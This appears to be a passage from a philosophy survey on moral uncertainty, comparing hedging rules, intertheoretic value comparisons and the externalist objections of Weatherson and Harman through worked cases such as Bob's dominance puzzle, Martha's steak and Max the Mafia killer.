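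MacAskill and colleagues propose absolutism about choiceworthiness. On this view, each option has some amount of choiceworthiness, and the amount depends on which moral theory is true. Two theories can therefore rank every option and gamble in the same way while one assigns differences in choiceworthiness that are twice as large. MacAskill and colleagues call the theory with the larger differences an "amplified" version of the other.

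Their example is Sophie, who used to think that her family and friends mattered more than strangers and now thinks that everyone matters equally. She may have decided that special relationships add no value, in which case her family matters less than she thought. Or she may have decided that she stands in such a relationship to everybody, in which case strangers matter more than she thought. She ends up with the same ranking either way, but more is at stake on the second view, and it would make sense for her to be disappointed only by the first.

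The argument from Sophie's case doesn't depend on hedging. MacAskill and colleagues also point out that absolutism easily makes sense of remarks like "this is better than I thought it was", which compare an actual amount of value with an imagined one. So they offer some of the independent support that Nissan-Rozen says is missing. How strong that support is depends on whether one thinks Sophie's two views really differ. A sceptic could say that they differ only in their explanations of why people matter.

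Absolutism explains what would make a comparison true, but doesn't settle which ones are. On this account, each value of k gives a distinct theory, and we have to divide our credence among these theories using the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases. If Bob splits his credence in T1 equally between a version with k = 0.5 and a version with k = 2, he gets the same results as if k were 1.25, and chooses c throughout. But his example is so abstract that it isn't clear how intuition could guide his credences about k.

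Risk raises a further problem. If choiceworthiness is a primitive quantity, a gamble could have less of it than the average of its outcomes, as l does on T1. MacAskill and colleagues could insist that this never happens, but then there would be no clash for them to address in their footnote. If they allow it, their account of comparisons makes Bob's case possible, and they have to rely on giving up Standard Dominance.

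### Comparisons built from choices

A different approach starts from what a morally uncertain person should do. MacAskill and colleagues attribute this view to Jacob Ross, and report that John Broome and Stefan Riedener also endorse it. Riedener's version is a form of constructivism, on which comparisons result from reasonable judgments about how to act under moral uncertainty rather than being facts we discover. Suppose Kate has a credence of 0.2 that she has a strong duty to give to the poor, and 0.8 in a common-sense view on which keeping the money is better. If she ought to give, then the difference in value between giving and keeping must be at least four times as large on the demanding view as on the common-sense view.

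MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation, since we think Kate should give only because we already think more is at stake on the demanding view. Constructivists can reply that expected utility theory similarly builds a person's utilities out of her preferences among gambles. But their account starts from judgments about hedging, so it can't meet Nissan-Rozen's demand for independent support. They would have to argue that the demand is unreasonable.

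However, this approach can cover theories that differ about risk, as long as each has a utility scale. Suppose Bob judges that someone evenly divided between T1 and T2 should be indifferent between A and B. That sets k at 1, so C is worth about 0.574 on average, while A and B are worth 0.5 each. Bob should then choose c in both states.

In the original case, however, Bob is indifferent between A and B and prefers both to C. No value of k fits those preferences. A constructivist would have to tell him to revise them, and the dominance principles would give him a reason to do so.

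### Deciding without comparisons

If value can't be compared across moral theories, a morally uncertain person still needs some way to choose. Before *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen argued in *Doing the best one can* (2012) that when someone can't assign exact degrees of moral value to her options without being arbitrary, the only rational choice is sometimes to use a lottery.

The thesis illustrates the idea with a case in which three patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. The first patient is a better candidate than the second, and the second is better than the third. But the third needs a kidney only because he gave one of his own to the first, who agreed that the third would have priority if they ever competed for one. Whoever gets the kidney, it seems that someone else should have had it.

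Nissan-Rozen's rule uses only the person's confidence that one act is better than another, not how much better it might be. She can choose an act if, compared with each alternative in turn, it is at least as likely as not to be better. If her judgments form a cycle, she should choose a lottery such that she thinks no available alternative is more likely than not to be better. He shows that such a lottery always exists by treating the choice as a game she plays against herself and applying John Nash's theorem about equilibria in symmetric games.

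One of his examples shows what the rule leaves out. Villages A, B and C have 100, 200 and 400 inhabitants. One village will be destroyed, and which one depends on the act and the state of the world.

| | State 1 (probability 4/9) | State 2 (3/9) | State 3 (2/9) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | B | B | B | 200 |
| Second act | A | C | C | about 267 |
| Third act | B | A | C | about 211 |

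The first act is more likely than not to turn out better than the second, because it does so in states 2 and 3. When the second and third acts lead to different results, the second is more likely to be better, and by the same test the third beats the first. Nissan-Rozen's solution is to give each act a one-third chance, which leads to about 226 expected deaths, compared with 200 for the first act. This is an objection only if the person can say how much worse one outcome is than another, but that seems easy here because the deaths can be counted.

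The rule also violates Moral Dominance in Bob's case, even though it makes no comparisons across theories. In the thesis, a person works out how likely one act is to be better than another by considering each state separately and weighting the results by the states' probabilities. In w1, Bob is 50 percent confident that l is better, since A beats C on T1 but not on T2, and he is equally confident of this in w2. The rule therefore treats l and c as equally good, although both of his theories rank c above l.

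"My Favorite Theory" avoids this, because Bob will choose c whichever theory he follows. If he then learns the state and sticks with the same theory, he may change his mind in one state but not in both. The familiar difficulty is that if we count every small variation as a separate theory, a person's favorite may be one in which she has hardly any credence. Tarsney suggests hedging among theories that are comparable and choosing the most plausible group when they are not, which would lessen this problem.

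MacAskill and colleagues prefer "variance voting" for theories that have a utility scale but no common unit. They rescale the theories so that the options' values have the same variance on each, and then maximize the average. Applying this to the utilities of A, B and C gives a k of about 1.005, and Bob chooses c whether or not he knows the state. The rescaling is meant to give the theories equal influence, not to measure how much is at stake on each.

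Another approach is to imagine the decision as a bargain among representatives of each theory. Under Nash's solution, they choose the option with the highest product of gains, where each gain is measured against what would happen if they failed to agree, and theories in which the person has more credence get more weight. Doubling all the gains on one theory multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice of unit makes no difference. The representatives would never settle on l when c was available, but the solution requires some account of what happens if they fail to agree.

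A person deciding how to spend money could also give each theory control of a share that matches her credence in it. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops this idea with a donor called J, whose two theories favor different charities. The example assumes that neither theory is risk-seeking about donations, because otherwise dividing the money could be a mistake on both theories. Suppose J has $100 and equal credence in each theory, and each theory values a donation to its favored charity at the square of the amount. A guaranteed $50 is then worth 2,500 on each theory, but an even chance of $100 is worth 5,000, so both would rank tossing a coin for all the money above splitting it.

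## How Weatherson's and Harman's objections differ

Lotteries, voting rules and bargains among theories are all answers to the question of what a person should do when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. Nissan-Rozen accepts the question and objects only to answers that use amounts of value. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, and Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, object more broadly. They think a person's moral doubts usually have no bearing on what she ought to do.

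### Steak, arsenic and the art gallery

Weatherson defends normative externalism, the view that what one ought to do depends on the true moral norms and not on one's beliefs about them. (He later developed it at book length in *Normative Externalism* (2019).) Factual uncertainty still matters on this view. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and has an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Using it would be seriously wrong, even if it is in fact sweetener. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and is almost sure that eating meat is permissible, and she is right. Weatherson thinks she does nothing wrong by ordering the steak.

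The simplest principle that would stop Martha from eating the steak is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Weatherson argues that nobody can comfortably believe this. If Martha is certain of the principle, and knows that she has a slight doubt about steak and none about tofu, she can deduce that eating the steak is wrong, so she can't coherently remain almost sure that it is permissible. Hedgers can avoid this problem by calling the choice "irrational" instead of "wrong", as Ted Lockhart does. Weatherson doesn't try to refute every such variant. He argues that Martha's situation is not much like Carla's, so there is little reason to look for a principle that covers both.

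Weatherson instead compares Martha to a man who is unsure what is good for him. On his way home, the man could stop at an art gallery whose art he knows is beautiful but won't move him. He is fairly sure, again correctly, that appreciating beauty is not in itself part of a good life, but a colleague he respects disagrees. He would give up almost nothing by stopping, yet he walks home, and Weatherson considers this perfectly rational. It would be irrational for the man to gamble with what his welfare actually consists of, which in the example is health, happiness and friendship, but it doesn't follow that he must protect everything that might turn out to be part of welfare.

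MacAskill and Ord reply that the man could presumably have spent the time on something he enjoys more. They therefore change the example to a choice between two equally long routes home, one of which passes great architecture he hasn't seen. They think he should take that route if there is some chance that seeing the architecture would be good for him. They also describe Charlie, who is confident that only pleasure matters but gives significant credence to the view that friendship and achievement matter too. Charlie can plug into a machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant but entirely fictional. They think plugging in would be too risky for him, even if only pleasure does matter.

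Rebecca's case is more persuasive than Charlie's, because readers who reject hedonism may find it hard to set their own view aside when they consider Charlie. Rebecca is evenly divided between hedonism and the view that a good life is one of self-realization. She can choose a life of pleasure with almost no self-realization, a life of self-realization with almost no pleasure, or a life with nearly as much pleasure as the first and nearly as much self-realization as the second (one less cocktail on the beach, one less morning of contemplation). MacAskill and Ord think she should choose the third. An externalist about welfare seems committed to saying that, if hedonism is true, Rebecca should give up nearly all the self-realization for the extra cocktail. That is hard to believe, though Weatherson admits that his view isn't intuitive.

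### Caring about morality as such

Weatherson's explanation of what is wrong with hedging concerns motives. In the example, Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and she doesn't have to. Her only reason to refuse the steak is that refusing might be right, so to act on it she would have to care about rightness as such, whatever it consists in. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson regards this as a kind of fetishism. A good person dives into a river because a child needs rescuing, and doesn't need to be motivated by the thought that rescuing is right.

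Weatherson acknowledges a difficulty for his view: we often admire people who make great sacrifices because they think something is right, even when they can't say why. He has to say that they are really moved by whatever makes the act right. He also accepts that one can properly avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might amount to free-riding. For example, it might be cowardly to eat meat that one hasn't killed oneself. He thinks this could be a reason against eating it, but a weak one, because such cowardice isn't especially heinous and the act probably isn't cowardly. He is considering both how likely the act is to be cowardly and how serious that would be, much as hedgers do. If moral theories disagree about how bad this sort of cowardice is, Nissan-Rozen's doubts about comparison apply to some of the caution that Weatherson permits.

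In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks distinguishes three versions of the charge. Acting from a fetishistic motive might be impermissible, might be vicious, or might deprive the act of moral worth because the person isn't responding to the reasons that make the act right. Hicks concentrates on the last version and grants that an act has moral worth only if it responds properly to moral reasons. But Hicks argues that some moral reasons are non-ideal, meaning that they apply to people in imperfect circumstances, such as uncertainty about morality. If Martha's doubt gives her a reason to be careful, she responds to a genuine moral reason when she is careful.

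An externalist will deny that Martha's doubt gives her any such reason, so Hicks's argument probably won't persuade Weatherson. But it does make the charge of fetishism less useful to him, because the charge seems to work only if one already thinks that moral doubts don't give people reasons, which is most of what he set out to defend.

Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies both that hedging requires concern for rightness as such and that such concern is bad. He adds that the quality of a person's motives is irrelevant, which seems right, since people can do what they ought to do for bad reasons. Hicks observes that someone who refused to hedge because hedging would lack moral worth would herself be too preoccupied with the moral worth of her acts.

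### False beliefs and blame

Harman uses the name "Uncertaintism" for the view that a person's moral credences are crucially relevant to how she should act. Her main argument against it is that if Uncertaintism is true, then people who do terrible things while certain that morality requires them are blameless. She holds that these people are not blameless, so Uncertaintism is false.

The first premise relies on a link between blame and what a person should do given her beliefs. If Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, and it turns out to be poison, she isn't to blame, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs count in the same way, someone who sincerely believes in a monstrous morality is also blameless. Harman's example is Max, who works for a Mafia family and is convinced that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people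 to protect the family's finances.

Harman thinks Max is a paradigm of a blameworthy person. Anne has an excuse because she doesn't know that she is giving her husband poison. Max knows that he is killing innocent people, and he is mistaken only about whether that makes his act wrong. We can explain why Anne is blameless without supposing that a mistake like Max's excuses anyone.

Harman proposes "Actualism" in place of Uncertaintism. On this view, a person should usually act on the true morality together with her beliefs about the facts. Harman applies it to a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 percent confident that he should keep the promise and that breaking it would be a fairly minor wrong. But he has been listening to a conservative speaker, and is now 10 percent confident that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. He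 has no doubts about the facts, since he knows that women drive as well as men. A risk-neutral hedger must tell him to refuse if teaching her would be more than nine times as serious a wrong as breaking the promise. Harman thinks that he should teach her, and that she could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

A natural reply is that the father shouldn't give the speaker's view that much credence, and that perhaps only justified credences should guide people. Harman answers that if testimony can justify false moral beliefs, it could justify Max's, and Max would still be to blame. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a hedger should use the credences she has or the ones she ought to have, so they need an answer to both versions of the argument.

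Harman says explicitly that her objection is not the fetishism charge. She criticizes Max for caring about the wrong things, whereas the fetishism charge is that someone cares about morality itself. A successful defense of the hedger's motives, by Hicks or anyone else, would therefore not affect Harman's argument.

### A rational "ought"

MacAskill and Ord say that both critics risk attacking a straw man, because they assume that hedgers are talking about what one morally ought to do. Most hedgers mean a rational "ought". MacAskill and colleagues, for example, call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer it. The link between this rational "ought" and blame is much less obvious. Max could be acting rationally given his beliefs and still be to blame, just as a competent burglar can act rationally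 and be to blame.

However, their definition includes conscientiousness as well as rationality, so they seem committed to saying that a conscientious person with Max's beliefs would kill. Harman could hardly accept this, because she thinks that believing such killings are required is itself a way of caring too little about the victims.

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and moral risk*, defends hedging with an account of rationality that doesn't mention blame. On this account, what it is rational for a person to do derives from her beliefs about the objective value of her options. If she thinks an option might be terrible and could avoid it with little sacrifice, then by ignoring that possibility she would fail to act on her own view of what is at stake.

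Harman has an example that challenges this idea. Mary is convinced that a certain way of reasoning is good and sees that it leads to some conclusion, but the reasoning is bad and her evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Harman says that Mary shouldn't believe the conclusion, even given what she thinks of the reasoning. A defender of Tarsney's approach can agree that the conclusion is unjustified but add that Mary would be incoherent if she trusted the reasoning and rejected its result. Max would be incoherent in the same way if he kept his beliefs about loyalty and spared his victims. Perhaps he should be incoherent, but then there are two standards, and hedging could be correct by one of them.

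Harman allows that in some contexts it is true that the father should refuse, but says this would be uninteresting, like a claim about what someone should believe if she ignored most of her evidence. Sepielli (2017) disagrees, arguing that the hedger's standard specifies what would count as a person's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. That seems interesting enough to someone who has to choose.

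Weatherson doubts that a rule for the morally uncertain can give hedgers the guidance they want from it. He imagines someone unsure whether theory X, Y or Z is true. On each theory, an act is permissible if its value is 0 or more.

| | X (credence 0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
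| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

Weatherson mistakenly gives D an expected value of −2, but this doesn't change the ranking. She should choose B if she should do whatever is most likely to be permissible, and D if she should maximize expected value. She isn't sure which rule is correct, so she avoids whatever comes last by either rule and chooses C. But she could doubt that policy too. Weatherson concludes that every theorist has to be "a little bit externalist", since any rule will apply to some people who sincerely reject it.

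This regress is as much a problem for Nissan-Rozen's earlier proposal about lotteries as it is for hedging, because a person could doubt that rule too. But doubts about which rule to follow also arise for purely factual risks, and nobody concludes that Carla may ignore the arsenic. The regress shows that some norms apply even to people who doubt them, and a rule for hedging could be one of those norms.

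### Why Bob's case doesn't trouble an externalist

If Harman is right about Max's case, it is also a counterexample to Moral Dominance. Max has credence in only one moral theory, which ranks killing above not killing, so Moral Dominance requires him to prefer killing. An externalist rejects the principle for this reason, and without it Nissan-Rozen's example does not force her to give up Standard Dominance.

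On Harman's view, what Bob ought to do depends on which theory is true. Neither T1 nor T2 favors l in both states, so the conflict does not arise. If a third theory that ranks l above c is true, he ought to choose l, even though both theories he takes seriously rank it lower.

Nissan-Rozen's argument does not depend on any premise about motives or blame, so the arithmetic would be the same whatever Bob's character. If everyone were certain that morality is risk-neutral, Bob's clash could not arise, but the externalists' arguments would still apply because they don't rely on a premise about risk.

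This is why a reply to one objection mostly doesn't answer the other. Giving up Standard Dominance answers the objection from Bob's case but doesn't show that Martha should order the tofu. Conversely, if Hicks is right about motives and Tarsney is right about rationality, but value is still incomparable across theories, then we have good reason to hedge but no way to do it.

Only some of the prudential cases require comparing amounts of value across theories. In the example of the two routes home, one route is better on one theory of welfare and no worse on the other, so no such comparison is needed, and Nissan-Rozen can agree with MacAskill and Ord. Rebecca does need one if she chooses by expected value. Suppose that each extreme life is worth 100 on one theory and 0 on the other, that the mixed life is worth 99 on both, and that a unit of value on the self-realization theory equals k units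 on the hedonist one. The mixed life then has the highest average for any k between about 1/99 and 99.

So a comparison is still needed, though a very rough one is enough. But a bargain between the two theories would also select the mixed life, without requiring a common unit, if failing to agree left both with 0. The example is therefore better evidence against Weatherson than against Nissan-Rozen.

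### Shared doubts about comparison

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden comes closest to holding both kinds of objection. He distinguishes what one objectively ought to do, which depends on the facts, from what one subjectively ought to do, which depends on one's beliefs about the facts. A "super-subjective" ought would also depend on one's moral uncertainty. Hedden tentatively suggests that the super-subjective ought has no important role in moral theory, which puts him with the externalists.

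But Hedden first attacks the expected-value rule on its own terms, using a choice about population. A policy would raise the number of people from 6 billion to 24 billion and cut average happiness from x to x/2. If total happiness is what matters, the policy adds 6 billion times x. If average happiness is what matters, it subtracts x/2. Taking these figures at face value, a person should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999 percent confident in the average view. He thinks this is crazy. We could multiply the average view's values by some large number, but that number would also fix how big a population increase must be to outweigh the loss in average happiness, and neither theory determines where that point should be.

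Hedden concludes that we can't compare the theories in a principled way unless we start with many judgments about what morally uncertain people should do. Nissan-Rozen makes nearly the same complaint when he says that the appeal of hedging is the only argument for believing in the comparisons. Hedden regards the expected-value rule, or some slight variant, as the only serious candidate for a formal theory, so he takes its failure to cast doubt on the whole project. Nissan-Rozen instead looks for a rule that doesn't need the comparisons.

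Harman also finds it very hard to say whether letting five people die is as bad for a utilitarian as killing one is for a Kantian, but her argument doesn't rely on this difficulty. She thinks that once we reject Uncertaintism, nothing of normative importance depends on the answer, so a complete theory of intertheoretic comparison would remove Nissan-Rozen's explanation of why hedging fails but not hers.
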